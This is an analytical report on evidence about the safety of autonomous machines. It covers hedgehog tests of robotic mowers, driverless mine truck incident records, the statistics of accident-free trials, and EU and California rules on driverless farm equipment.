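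Some mowers cut the bodies badly, while others consistently did no harm, so the danger is avoidable. Pivoting blades, skid plates and front-wheel drive were associated with less damage. But when Rasmussen and colleagues tested 19 models for *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (2024), the technical features they examined made no clear difference, although the animal's size did, especially its height. A designer who relied on the features from the first study might therefore gain little. The researchers responded by designing a standard test so that each model could be judged by how it performs.

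Tests on hedgehog carcasses can't show whether a live animal would escape. For *Facing Danger* (2024), Rasmussen and colleagues placed 50 live hedgehogs in front of an approaching mower with its blades disabled. The hedgehogs' reactions varied widely, and they were generally less bold the second time, unlike people who grow used to a robot. Some hedgehogs would probably escape a mower that injures carcasses, but an owner can't count on it. Keeping the mower in its dock at night costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on how the hedgehog reacts or whether the sensor detects it.

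### From a staged test to an accident rate

The rate of accidents depends on roughly three things:

accidents per hour = encounters per hour × chance the machine fails to stop × chance the person doesn't get clear

A staged test estimates only how often a machine misses people, and only in the encounters the testers chose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the people a tractor meets are standing in the open, and it misses 0.1% of them. The other 10% are crouching or partly hidden, and it misses 20% of those. Overall it misses about 2.1%, and nearly all of those missed are crouching or partly hidden. A test with standing dummies would give 0.1%, about 20 times too low, even if it were run correctly.

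Small numbers of test runs add to the uncertainty. If a machine stops for a dummy in 30 runs out of 30, its true miss rate in those conditions could be nearly 10%. The French test takes about five days, which is too short for hundreds of runs in every posture, crop and kind of weather. AgrifoodTEF says that the report belongs exclusively to the customer, so a farm worker will see the results only if the manufacturer shares them.

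Failing a staged test is much stronger evidence than passing one. A machine that hits a motionless dummy on dry ground in good light will very likely hit people, and engineers can discover this failure without hurting anyone. Staged tests are also good for comparing two versions of the same software, as long as the targets include the hard cases.

Hedgehog research has not established the risk per night of mowing, even though tests and recorded injuries both suggest that mowers harm hedgehogs. The carcass tests showed that some mowers can cut hedgehogs. Anne Berger (2024), in *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany*, then collected 370 cases of hedgehogs found with cuts, nearly half of which died. But cuts don't always identify the machine, many injured animals presumably die unseen, and nobody counted the nights when a mower and a hedgehog shared a lawn without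 harm.

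## Incident records: what driverless mine trucks and tractors show

Mines can count much of what goes uncounted on a lawn at night, because driverless haul trucks work the same private roads around the clock, their owners log the hours, and Western Australia requires mines to report serious incidents. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a report for the American workplace-safety institute NIOSH, dates the first commercial fleets to 2008, in Chile and Australia. By 2022 there were 1,070 such trucks worldwide, 706 of them in Australia.

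More than 90% of Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara, Western Australia's iron ore region, now run autonomously, according to the magazine MINE, and the nearby Roy Hill mine finished converting all 78 of its trucks in late 2025.

But the public record covers only a small part of the world's fleet. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) puts the total at 5,684 trucks in July 2026, including some that are equipped to run without a driver but don't do so. China has 68% of the total. Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for detailed incident reports around the world and found them only in Australia. They also searched records of 91,957 American mine incidents from 2010 to 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment.

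### One mine, two figures

In the most detailed study, driverless trucks had only a slightly lower incident rate than driven trucks. In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) found 998 truck incidents in the database of one Western Australian mine for the financial years 2014 to 2018, as it changed from driven to driverless trucks. Driven trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks 866, or 11% fewer. If both kinds of truck were equally prone to incidents, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

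*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, a University of Queensland paper by Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), reports that the incident rate at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine fell by more than 90% as the mine introduced driverless trucks.

Both figures come from the same 998 incidents. Pascoe and colleagues don't name their mine, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify it as Jimblebar, and the Queensland paper cites Pascoe's team as its source. The 11% figure compares two kinds of truck over the whole period, while the 90% figure compares the whole mine's incident rate in its first year (589 per million hours) with the rate in its last (51).

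Switching to driverless trucks can't explain a fall of that size. If a mine replaced all its driven trucks, and each kind kept its average rate, the mine's rate would fall only from 968 to 866. The rest of the fall would have to come from something that changed over time, such as better software, more experienced staff or less reporting.

The numbers also seem to contain a mistake. The mine averaged 921 incidents per million hours over the whole period, which implies about 1.08 million hours of driving. But the yearly rates were 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51, all below that average, which is impossible if both use the same data. The yearly rates must therefore be based on more hours, or fewer incidents, than the overall average.

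The last year's rate, 51 incidents per million hours, looks the most doubtful. If driverless incidents rose from year to year, as Pascoe and colleagues describe, the last year had at least a fifth of the 432, or about 86. At that rate, 86 incidents would take 1.7 million hours, more than the total for all five years. The study doesn't list the hours for each year, so a reader can't tell which figure is wrong. Until somebody publishes those hours, neither the 11% nor the 90% is a safe basis for a decision.

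The larger figure has nonetheless spread. In slides about automated mining equipment, McNinch, an engineer at NIOSH's Spokane research division, cites "a NIOSH/Queensland study" for the fall from 590 to 51 and concludes that automation can greatly improve safety. A reader who sees the figure in all three places might mistake it for three separate findings.

### What the mine counted as an incident

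The types of incident are more informative than the total. The hours and the injury rates below follow from the study's counts and average rates, so they share any error in those rates:

| | Driven trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Approximate hours | 585,000 | 499,000 |
| Incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries to drivers or technicians | 136 | 3 |
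| Injuries per million hours | 233 | 6 |
| Most common hazard | Driver awareness (25%) | Road conditions (27%) |

The injury rate was 97% lower for driverless trucks, mainly because there was no driver on board who could be injured. Haul truck drivers spend long hours in a jolting seat while excavators drop rock into the tray behind them, and most of the injuries were to backs, shoulders and necks. This benefit is hard to see in the overall incident rate, which counts a back injury the same as a truck drifting out of its lane.

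Lane breaches were the largest group of driverless incidents, with 190. The next largest, with 135, was the system detecting a possible collision between a truck and another machine. Many of these were probably real near misses in which the detection worked, whereas a driver who brakes for a grader is unlikely to report it. Without these 135 incidents, the driverless rate would be about 595 per million hours, or 39% below the driven rate instead of 11%.

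Other reporting habits made the driverless trucks look safer. Pascoe and colleagues knew of certain incidents that they couldn't find in the database, and discovered that staff had filed a significant share of the driverless incidents under "financial" impact instead of "safety," presumably because nobody was aboard to be hurt. Anyone who searched only the safety records would have greatly overestimated how safe the trucks were.

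Like the injury counts, company collision figures are lower at mines with driverless trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that Rio Tinto recorded 0.27 near-miss collisions per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its other sites. BHP reports 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its mines without driverless trucks. Most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia, so differences in roads, training or reporting could explain part of the tenfold gap, but probably not all of it. Definitions also vary widely. Rio Tinto's rate for driven trucks is about 350 times lower than Jimblebar's because it includes only one narrow kind of event.

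### Two trucks in the rain

On March 16, 2019, two driverless trucks collided at Jimblebar in heavy rain. According to the regulator's summary, quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, an empty truck lost traction, left its lane and entered the path of a loaded one. Mining Technology reported that the empty truck was travelling at 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h. Canadian Mining Journal's *IRON ORE* reported that nobody was nearby and that work resumed within hours.

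The trucks had no means of recognizing a wet road. As Pascoe and colleagues explain, a driver sees the rain, slows down and warns the others by radio, whereas driverless trucks depend on traction control and on staff who enter a lower speed limit for the affected roads. On that Saturday nobody had entered one. Andrew Chaplyn, the state's director of mine safety, said that BHP had not limited the trucks' speed for the unexpected rain, and his department issued the mine with an improvement notice. (The state's code of practice for autonomous mining had little advice on rain beyond suspending work in bad weather.)

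If rain reduces a truck's braking rate to a quarter of its dry value, the truck has to halve its speed to stop in the same distance. Staff have to choose the new speed limit while the rain is falling, and in a remote control room they may not know how wet the road is until somebody in the pit tells them.

A driverless truck's automatic response to a slide can make the slide worse. In July 2017, a driverless truck at a Western Australian mine was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost their grip. It braked to 9 km/h and stayed in its lane. Then it strayed from its programmed path, which triggered emergency braking, and it slid into the bank of earth at the roadside. Mines spray ramps with water to keep dust down, and investigators found that this one had been given too much. They also found that the truck had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues comment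 that emergency braking may not be the best response to a slide. Braking hard when a truck leaves its lane works only if the tires can grip, and trucks often leave their lane because the tires have lost their grip.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that ten of the 53 driverless truck incidents in the regulator's public summaries from January 2010 to May 2021 involved loss of traction. In February 2020, eleven months after the Jimblebar collision, a driverless truck hit the back of another on a ramp after rain.

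They think that an alert, experienced driver would probably have noticed the wet road and slowed down. But drivers also lose control. MSHA's *July 6, 2026 Fatality* (2026), a notice from the US federal mine safety agency, reports that a miner died that day when his haul truck collided with another. MSHA's *October 28, 2025 Fatality* (2025) describes the death of a driver whose truck went over the bank beside the road and into a flooded pit. A driverless truck might also have crashed in either place, but without a driver on board.

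### A safe stop that ended while people were boarding

The second case began with a stop that worked. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the department that then regulated Western Australia's mines, reconstructs what happened on December 29, 2019:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped.
2. Staff believed that the trucks had lost their connection and couldn't resume by themselves, so they sent two operators to board them and drive them away.
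3. In fact the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connections, and the system was keeping a virtual "safety bubble" around those vehicles.
4. Meanwhile, staff were deactivating the disconnected vehicles in the system. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared.
5. With nothing left to hold them, the trucks went back to their last command. They sounded two blasts of the horn and drove forward.

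One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The misunderstanding was about the kind of stop. A suspended truck is safe to approach, but these trucks were in "exception mode," a pause that ends as soon as its cause goes away. Lights on each truck showed its mode, but the operators didn't look at them. DMIRS suggests earlier communication faults may have made people less wary. It also lists two weaknesses in the system: staff could override a critical safety function, and the trucks couldn't detect a person about to climb aboard.

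After the trailer failed, the stop, the bubble, the restart and the horn all worked as designed, but together they moved two trucks toward people on foot. Testing each part separately would probably not have revealed the danger, which is why Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend methods for finding harmful combinations of normal behavior.

This case also shows that short incident reports can mislead. The regulator's original summary described two trucks that had "lost communication," but according to the full report, they had not. A researcher with only the summary would have blamed the trucks' radio link and missed the problem with the bubble.

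At least three other incidents began with a stopped truck:

- At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, a communications fault stopped a truck that was in position to reverse toward an excavator. Mining Monthly reports that the excavator's operator climbed out, and was on the way back to the cab when the connection returned and the truck reversed into the machine.
- At the Christmas Creek iron ore mine in February 2019, a reversing truck stopped when its connection failed. When the connection returned, the truck detected a parked truck behind it and stayed still, but then reversed into it anyway. The company's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed.
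- In October 2018, a worker boarded a stopped truck on a ramp to drive it away by hand. The truck took some time to start broadcasting its position again, so the system didn't know it was moving when the worker drove into the path of a passing driverless truck.

Nobody was hurt in the first of these, and the summaries of the other two mention no injuries. But each shows that a stopping rule has a cost as well as a benefit. A stop prevents some collisions, but if a person then has to walk up to the machine, it also exposes that person to it:

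injuries caused by the rule = number of stops × share that need a visit × risk per visit

If a hypothetical mine's trucks stop 2,000 times a year because they lose their connection, one stop in ten needs a visit, and one visit in 10,000 ends in a serious injury, the stopping rule causes one serious injury every 50 years. The rule is worth having if it prevents more injuries than that, as it very likely does. Halving the visits would halve this risk without reducing the protection. DMIRS therefore asks mines to consider moving stopped trucks by remote control, and to make sure that field workers can tell when a truck is safe to approach.

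A farmer who walks up to a Deere tractor that has stopped because of dust, believing it will stay stopped, is in the same position as the two operators. The farmer is also probably alone, with no control room to call first.

### Wrong maps and busy supervisors

In the most common type of incident in the Western Australian summaries, a vehicle with a driver crossed a driverless truck's path. This accounted for 18 of the 53, and seven of those ended in a collision, even though the vehicles normally carried a screen showing where the trucks were going.

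Some drivers misread the screen or were looking at it when they should have been watching the road. But in 2014, the driver of a water cart at Jimblebar met a truck at an intersection that existed in the control system but that nobody had marked on the ground, according to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The control room had sent the truck around a turning loop, and the cart was coming the other way. The truck was doing about 40 km/h when it detected the cart, and it couldn't stop in time.

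The map can also wrongly allow a machine into an area. In May 2018, someone entered an incorrect boundary for a driverless drill rig. The rig followed that boundary in its software and drove past a correctly placed line of cones into an area where people were working. They saw it coming and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 m from a drill with an operator.

One near miss may have come from too much trust in the driverless trucks. A pickup or similar light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 m in front of a turning truck, which braked and stopped. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver was relying on the truck to stop. If the road had been wet, the truck might have slid into the vehicle.

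A collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019 shows what can happen when one person supervises several machines. A trainee was overseeing three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a remote station, which showed four camera views of whichever bulldozer the trainee selected and small views of the others. While the trainee was looking for a fault on one bulldozer, another reversed into an excavator with an operator inside. The bulldozer pushed the excavator sideways and kept hitting it as it drove toward its programmed coordinates, until the bulldozer lost traction and the control system shut it down. This took about 14 seconds, and the excavator operator was unhurt.

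The mine had a rule that excavators should stay out of an active bulldozer's lane, but no collision avoidance system was working at the time. The supervisor's screen showed the bulldozer that crashed, but a person dealing with one machine's fault can't reliably notice a danger in a small picture of another. Each extra machine makes such a crash more likely, unless the machines can stop by themselves.

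### Newer records

Fleets have grown quickly since 2021, but public information hasn't kept up. The Western Australian regulator now issues monthly incident summaries, such as WorkSafe Mines Safety's *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025). The regulator's overview of vehicle incidents, *Traffic management and vehicle interaction*, describes each collision or rollover in a sentence or two. It doesn't give the hours the vehicles worked or separate driverless trucks from the rest, so readers can't tell from it whether the incident rate for driverless trucks is rising or falling.

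News from elsewhere usually comes from people with something at stake. Reuters' *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025) reports a union's statement that a driverless truck hit a mechanical shovel at BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile on August 25, 2025, and that another had overturned a week earlier. A longer version of the story, by Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, includes BHP's reply that one of the incidents had happened in March and that the shovel collision put nobody at risk. The company had announced the full rollout of 33 driverless trucks there the month before. Without their operating hours or an accident count for trucks with drivers, nobody outside the company can tell whether two accidents in a fleet of that size reflect a safety problem or chance.

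Claims that autonomous haul trucks have caused no injuries depend on which trucks and injuries are counted. The truck maker Komatsu states in *AHS and Safety*, an article it paid to place in a trade magazine, that there have been no injuries related to autonomous haul trucks since 2008. Pascoe and colleagues recorded three injuries at one mine. One technician hurt a shoulder while lifting a fuel hose, another was injured during a truck test when the brakes engaged suddenly, and a third put a hand into a spinning lidar that looked as if it had stopped. Komatsu may be counting only its own trucks, or only injuries caused by a truck driving itself.

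According to AMSJ's *Haul truck runs over light vehicle*, an electrician at Rio Tinto's Brockman 4 mine was working on a stationary autonomous truck when it moved and crushed a vehicle parked beside it. Early reports did not blame the autonomous system. Here too, whether the accident counts depends on whether the rate covers all accidents involving driverless trucks or only those caused by the autonomous system, and anyone publishing a rate should state which definition it uses.

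### From mines to farms

Tractors with drivers also kill people, and California recorded 14 tractor deaths from 2017 to 2022, including nine crushings. A crushing victim can be a driver under an overturned tractor or a person on foot under its wheels. Removing the driver prevents the first kind of death, but it could make the second more likely if the machine is worse than a driver at noticing people. A fair comparison of driven and driverless tractors would therefore need to count the two separately.

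Comparing the death rates of driverless and driven tractors would also require the hours each worked. If California's tractors worked 20 million hours a year (an invented figure), fourteen deaths in six years would be one per 8.6 million hours. A driverless fleet would have to work about 26 million hours without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was lower. A fleet of 1,000 tractors, each working 300 hours a year, would take 86 years to do that. An accident-free trial, such as the one by the California tractor maker Monarch, is therefore far too small to show that driverless tractors have a lower death rate.

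Farms therefore need to learn from near misses, which are much more common than deaths but easier to overlook. The regulator's summaries for all of Western Australia contain 53 driverless truck incidents in more than 11 years, while Jimblebar's own database contains 432 in five years. Most of the incidents at that mine did not have to appear in the public record. A farm where one person works alone may have no internal database, and an injury form that lists only "tractor" won't show whether anybody was driving.

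The mines' rates don't transfer directly to farms. A mine can require vehicles to broadcast their position to the trucks, and require an escort for any vehicle without the equipment. Pascoe and colleagues recorded only four cases in which a vehicle got separated from its escort. On a farm, a neighbor's pickup or a child on a bicycle has no transmitter, so a tractor has to rely on its cameras, and each encounter is probably riskier than in a mine. But a field may have no visitors for days, and an 18-tonne tractor at tillage speed is easier to stop than a 400-tonne truck at 60 km/h.

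The types of failure are a better guide for farmers than the failure rates. Rain can make a farm track as slippery as a haul road, the boundary in the software can differ from the actual fence, and a stopped machine can restart while someone is beside it. A farmer can check for all three before the first night's work without knowing how often they happen.

Driverless machines could also make near misses easier to count, because they record what happens around them. The driver of the light vehicle that passed within 10 m of a turning truck never reported it, and the mine found out from the truck's recordings. Tractors with cameras could capture similar events, but whoever holds the recordings would have to search them for near misses, count the operating hours, and publish both figures.

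## Rules and the evidence regulators ask for

From January 2027, European law will let manufacturers sell driverless field robots that meet a list of design requirements, even if no one has measured how often such robots injure people. California, by contrast, bars most driverless machines from fields with workers in them until someone produces a safety record, which is very hard to do while the ban is in place.

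### What a European supervisor may do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) covers machinery of all kinds and applies from January 20, 2027. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that ensures its own essential safety functions in its working area without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function, which lets a supervisor elsewhere receive information and alerts through a device and give the machine a few orders. The surveillance may be "non permanent," so the supervisor does not have to watch continuously.

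The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The device must accept these orders only while the protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly (by camera, for example). Read literally, this would prevent a supervisor whose video had frozen from ordering a stop, which the drafters presumably did not intend.

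The device must also show completely and accurately what the machine is doing, and warn of present or impending dangers that need the supervisor's intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. Its own control system must keep performing its safety functions while carrying out an order, so a supervisor's order to start shouldn't make a robot hit a person its sensors have detected.

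John Deere's system lets the supervisor order the machine to drive around a fallen branch, but that order isn't on the list. A manufacturer could argue that the supervisor only restarts the machine, which then finds its own way. That argument is weaker if the supervisor draws the detour.

### A supervisor who is asleep or out of coverage

The supervisory function is arguably active while the farmer sleeps, provided the phone is on, connected and loud enough to wake the farmer. The requirements cover how manufacturers design machines, and the definition of the function describes a device rather than a person's state of mind.

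A warning of impending danger does little good if the farmer takes two minutes to wake up and look, because a tractor moving at 5 m/s covers 600 m in that time. The machine therefore has to handle any sudden danger by itself, and the supervisor's job is to decide what happens after it stops. The section on supervision sets no maximum response time. A manufacturer could state one and have the machine stop if the supervisor doesn't acknowledge an alert in time.

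The rule is less clear when coverage is lost. A phone with no signal can't receive alerts or send orders, so on the natural reading the function is inactive and the machine has to stop. The text doesn't give a grace period. The regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives "within a specified time," but the section on autonomous machines has no matching clause. A strict inspector could conclude that a ten-second dropout must halt the robot, while a lenient one might accept an app that is switched on but disconnected.

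The strict reading would rule out a lot of land, including the 17% of French farmland with no usable signal in La Rocca and colleagues' model. Where the signal is too weak for video, still pictures may not let a supervisor see the machine's *movement*.

### Fences, sensors and the tractor exclusion

Manufacturers can protect bystanders by enclosing the machine's work zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or by fitting the machine with devices that detect people, domestic animals such as cows, and other obstacles nearby. The risk assessment determines whether a machine needs one or both. Few farmers will enclose a 100-hectare wheat field, so most field robots will presumably rely on detection. A hare or a hedgehog counts as an obstacle only if it could endanger a person, a domestic animal or the machine's safe operation.

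The regulation excludes agricultural and forestry tractors covered by Regulation 167/2013, a separate EU law on tractors, as well as systems and parts made for them. It covers machinery mounted on those tractors. The most specific rules on supervision may therefore not apply to the machines that can do the most harm. A light weeding robot would normally need a supervisory function, while an 18-tonne tractor with a driverless kit might not.

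European rules do require evidence from machines already in use. When the European Commission decides which types of machinery to list for stricter checks before sale, it must consider known accidents and serious close calls. Member states must supply this data every five years for the listed types and for any types whose absence from the list concerns them.

### California's operator rule

In California, Cal/OSHA enforces workplace safety rules and can grant temporary exemptions, called experimental variances. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, whose seven members the governor appoints, writes the rules.

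Section 3441(b) of the state's safety code requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to have "an operator stationed at the vehicular controls." Kernazitskas (2022), in *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*, dates the section to the mid to late 1970s. According to Agri-Pulse, it was meant to prevent rollovers and stop people jumping off moving machines. One exception lets the operator of a furrow-guided machine stay off it if the operator has a good view and remains within 10 feet of the controls, and the machine goes no faster than 2 mph.

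At a 2022 hearing, Steven Fennimore, a weed scientist at the University of California, Davis, described watching an autonomous weeder work in a 20-acre field in 2019. An attendant was running behind the machine to comply with the rule, though the field was otherwise empty (Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, *Public Meeting and Business Meeting*, 2022).

Manufacturers first tried to change the rule in November 2018, when their trade association asked the board to let people operate automated equipment without being on the machine if they followed the manufacturer's instructions. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2019) denied the petition in May 2019, after Cal/OSHA reported that there was very little data to establish a safety record.

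Monarch Tractor, a California company that made electric tractors able to run with or without a driver, then sought an exemption. In August 2021 Cal/OSHA granted it a variance of up to five years for two employers in Northern California. Kernazitskas explains that the tractor had to give an alert when it detected an employee 16 to 33 feet away, slow down at 7 to 16 feet, and stop if anyone came within 7 feet.

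That December, Monarch asked the board to open the same route to everyone. Under its proposal, a manufacturer's technology would first run for up to 500 hours or a year with an operator aboard. It would then run another 500 hours, across all four seasons, with a remote operator on site and nobody aboard. Any accident or close call would block progress to the next stage. Cal/OSHA recommended denying the petition because there was too little data. The board's staff wanted an advisory committee to work out the details, including how a machine should restart after a stop. In June 2022 the board rejected the petition by four votes to three, as Precision Farming Dealer (2022) reported. The proposed decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board called rulemaking premature and directed staff to monitor Monarch's variance.

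In August 2024, Cal/OSHA shifted its position, clarifying in a memo that farms could use driverless tractors if no workers were in the danger zone. Angela Godwin, Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner, told The Mendocino Voice that, as she understood it, the rule doesn't apply to a field with no employees in it because the field isn't a place of employment. Cal/OSHA hasn't confirmed that reading. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau told Rice Farming that the memo gave farmers some clarity, but that many jobs need people nearby.

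In November 2024 the board finally ordered an advisory committee, which was also to plan how to collect data. It first met on March 26, 2025, the date in Neidhardt (2025), in *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting*, and held its third and last meeting in Salinas that August. Staff then gave the board four options, which Agri-Pulse summarizes:

- Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields with people.
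- Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, loosely following the state's rules for driverless cars.
- Have Cal/OSHA approve each machine before it goes on sale, with prompt reporting of accidents and near misses.
- Take no new action, and leave companies to apply for variances.

On November 19, 2025, Monarch, the company whose trial the board had been waiting for, filed notices laying off 97 workers, effective that day. Its variance was due to expire on August 6, 2026, unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

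The Mendocino Voice checked every Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board agenda from January through August 2026 and found no item on autonomous equipment. The board has since scheduled a first stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment, seven and a half years after the first denial. Its *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists the meeting for December 1, 2026, online, and gives the sections of the code under discussion as "TBD."

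### What 1,300 hours can show

Monarch's Jake Winters told the 2022 hearing that the company's technology had logged more than 1,300 hours in autonomous modes. It had identified 131,758 people nearby, he said, with no accidents, injuries or close calls.

If accidents happen at random at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). That chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3, because ln 20 ≈ 3. At 95% confidence, then, T accident-free hours rule out only rates higher than

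3 ÷ T accidents per hour

For Monarch this is 3 ÷ 1,300, or about 2.3 accidents per 1,000 hours. A tractor that bad, working 300 hours a year, would have an accident about every 17 months. Longer records narrow the range slowly:

| Hours without an accident | Highest rate still plausible, per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 500 | 6.0 |
| 1,300 | 2.3 |
| 7,800 | 0.38 |
| 30,000 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 |

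The third row is roughly what the full five-year variance would have produced, assuming all 1,300 hours came from its first ten months and the pace stayed the same. Even then, the true rate could plausibly have been one accident per 2,600 hours. So although the trial the board was waiting for could have revealed that a tractor was dangerous, it couldn't have shown that one was safe.

Winters also didn't say how many of the hours were driverless. If the variance had the stages that Monarch later proposed for everyone, an operator was aboard for many of those hours and could have prevented an accident.

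The 131,758 detections don't show how often the tractor misses people, because it can count only those it detects. If each detection were a separate encounter and the tractor had missed nobody, its miss rate would very likely be below one in 44,000, but one picker who works beside it all morning may appear in the count hundreds of times. To calculate a miss rate, somebody would have to know how many people were there, from a second set of sensors or from people checking the video.

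A short trial is a much better test of safety if it counts close calls as well as accidents. Suppose a machine averages one accident per 1,000 driverless hours. It has a 61% chance of completing a 500-hour trial without an accident, so a test that counted only accidents would usually pass it. If it also averages ten close calls for every accident, its chance of completing the trial without a close call is below 1%.

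A strength of Monarch's proposed stages was that they used this stricter test. But a single close call would stop a company from advancing, which would give the company a strong incentive not to report it. A better rule would require companies to provide the recordings and have someone else count the close calls.

### The evidence trap

In Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards proxy data in autonomous agriculture*, Michael Miiller of the state's winegrape growers says the committee faced the problem at its first meeting that the state needs data to update the law but must collect it under the current law. The operator rule bars driverless work around people, even though doing such work would show whether it is safe.

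A variance offers a legal way around this problem, and Monarch's allowed workers in the field, according to Anne Katten of the CRLA Foundation, which advocates for farmworkers. But when staff wrote their 2025 report, only Monarch had completed the process, although a second company, Agtonomy, had applied that January. Two farms also can't cover the range of crops, slopes and weather in which rare failures appear.

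Since the 2024 memo, farms have been able to gather data in empty fields. That data could show how often a machine leaves its boundary, stops for dust or needs someone to visit it, but not how it behaves when a picker steps out from behind a vine. Data from other states would help more. Fennimore noted that farms around Yuma, Arizona, grow the same winter vegetables as Salinas in fields full of workers, and that Arizona doesn't regulate the machines in this way. But the committee found almost no injury data from California or abroad, mainly because accident reports don't distinguish driverless tractors from ordinary ones.

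California could fix that last problem without changing the operator rule. It could add a box to the injury form to record whether anyone was driving. This would cost almost nothing, though it wouldn't provide data on hours worked.

### The case for each side

The best argument from growers and manufacturers is that delay harms people too. While the rule stays in place, people continue to breathe dust, handle pesticides and ride tractors that can overturn. Little told the board that removing the person from the hazard is the most effective protection, ahead of seatbelts and filtered cabs. The rule also applies only to agriculture, so similar machines already work without a rider in California's parks and along its roadsides. Delay can also put the companies that would produce the evidence out of business. The investor Connie Bowen told the board that startups raising 18 months of funding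 at a time can't wait a year or more for a permit before they earn anything.

Labor organizations have a good reply to the claim that machines are safer than people. Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation argued that the safest tractor has both a driver and sensors, because each can catch the other's mistakes. This helps less when dust or tall vines hide a person from both, and the driver would still face the risks of riding. But the argument is strong for vineyards at harvest, when many people on foot share the rows with one driver.

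They also questioned the data. David Harrison, the board's labor representative, noted that both Monarch farms were family-owned and had no union, and that immigrant workers without representation are the least likely to report a danger. The absence of reported incidents may therefore partly reflect fear of reporting. Harrison also recalled the 1,300 hours as 1,300 workers, which suggests the figures had not been presented clearly. Katten worried about a worker who has fallen in the tractor's path, and person detectors have done much worse with people on the ground.

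Cal/OSHA has to judge whether a driverless tractor is as safe as one with an operator, and in 2022 nobody could have shown that it was. A rule change would also have covered every manufacturer, including ones much less careful than Monarch. Stavros Vougloukas, a robotics engineer at the University of California, Davis, wanted faster progress, but he told the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board that the petition's wording was too vague to ensure a minimum level of safety. The general principles in ISO 18497 couldn't ensure it either.

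The board was therefore right to refuse the petition as written, but it should have accepted the committee its own staff had recommended. Board member Laura Stock wanted to see the data before bringing people together to discuss them. Her colleague Chris Laszcz-Davis replied that the people affected should help decide what data to collect. Laszcz-Davis had the better argument, since a committee in 2022 could have asked for a union site, independent counting of close calls and a record of missed detections while Monarch could still provide them. The committee first met almost three years later, eight months before the layoffs.

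The two sides were also closer than the vote suggests. Vougloukas proposed a template variance that other companies could use, with clear benchmarks for moving to larger trials. Katten opposed the petition but said it might soon be time to consider more variances, if worker advocates heard about them first. Adding sites, including at least one with a union, would have given both of them much of what they asked for.

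### Starting with small, slow machines

The first of the four staff options would let a limited class of machines work around people. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* gives the proposed limits as 500 pounds, 20 horsepower and 2 mph, and notes that commercial ride-on mowers travel at 8 to 12 mph.

Such limits are physically sound because a moving machine's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. At 2 mph, a 500-pound robot carries about 90 joules, roughly as much as an adult walking briskly. An 18-tonne tractor at 5 m/s carries 225,000 joules, or 2,500 times as much. With a reaction time of 0.6 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the small robot would stop in about 0.75 m, so it might stop in time even if it detected an obstacle late.

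Limits on weight and speed don't cover every hazard, though. A slow robot can carry a spinning blade, and a 500-pound robot can crush someone lying in a crop row. The rule would need separate limits for tools.

The limits would also exclude useful machines, including the 900-pound Thorvald vineyard robots. A robot covering a strip 2 m wide at 2 mph treats about 1.6 acres an hour, so it would take about 125 hours to cover the 200 acres of vineyard at Hopland. That pace may suit weeding or carrying trays, but not tillage.

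The option would be much more useful if the small machines also recorded near misses. Agri-Pulse lists near-miss reporting under a different option, one requiring approval for each machine, but John Shutske of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and other safety experts recommended "black-box" recording as part of a layered approach. If 200 small robots each worked 500 hours a year around people, they would total 100,000 hours, over 70 times Monarch's total in 2022. At a hypothetical rate of one near miss per 1,000 hours, investigators would have 100 cases a year to study, probably with few serious injuries.

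Some of this evidence would also apply to larger machines, such as how often people enter a row, what they do there, and whether workers walk up to a stopped robot. Detection rates might apply too if a tractor used the same cameras and software, though its cameras would sit higher and its tools would raise more dust. Evidence about the consequences of a missed detection would not apply. People may also keep farther away from a tractor than from a robot the size of a large dog kennel.

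The recordings would have to include quiet periods, so that reviewers could check random stretches of video for people the robot missed. Workers should be able to report events without going through their employer.

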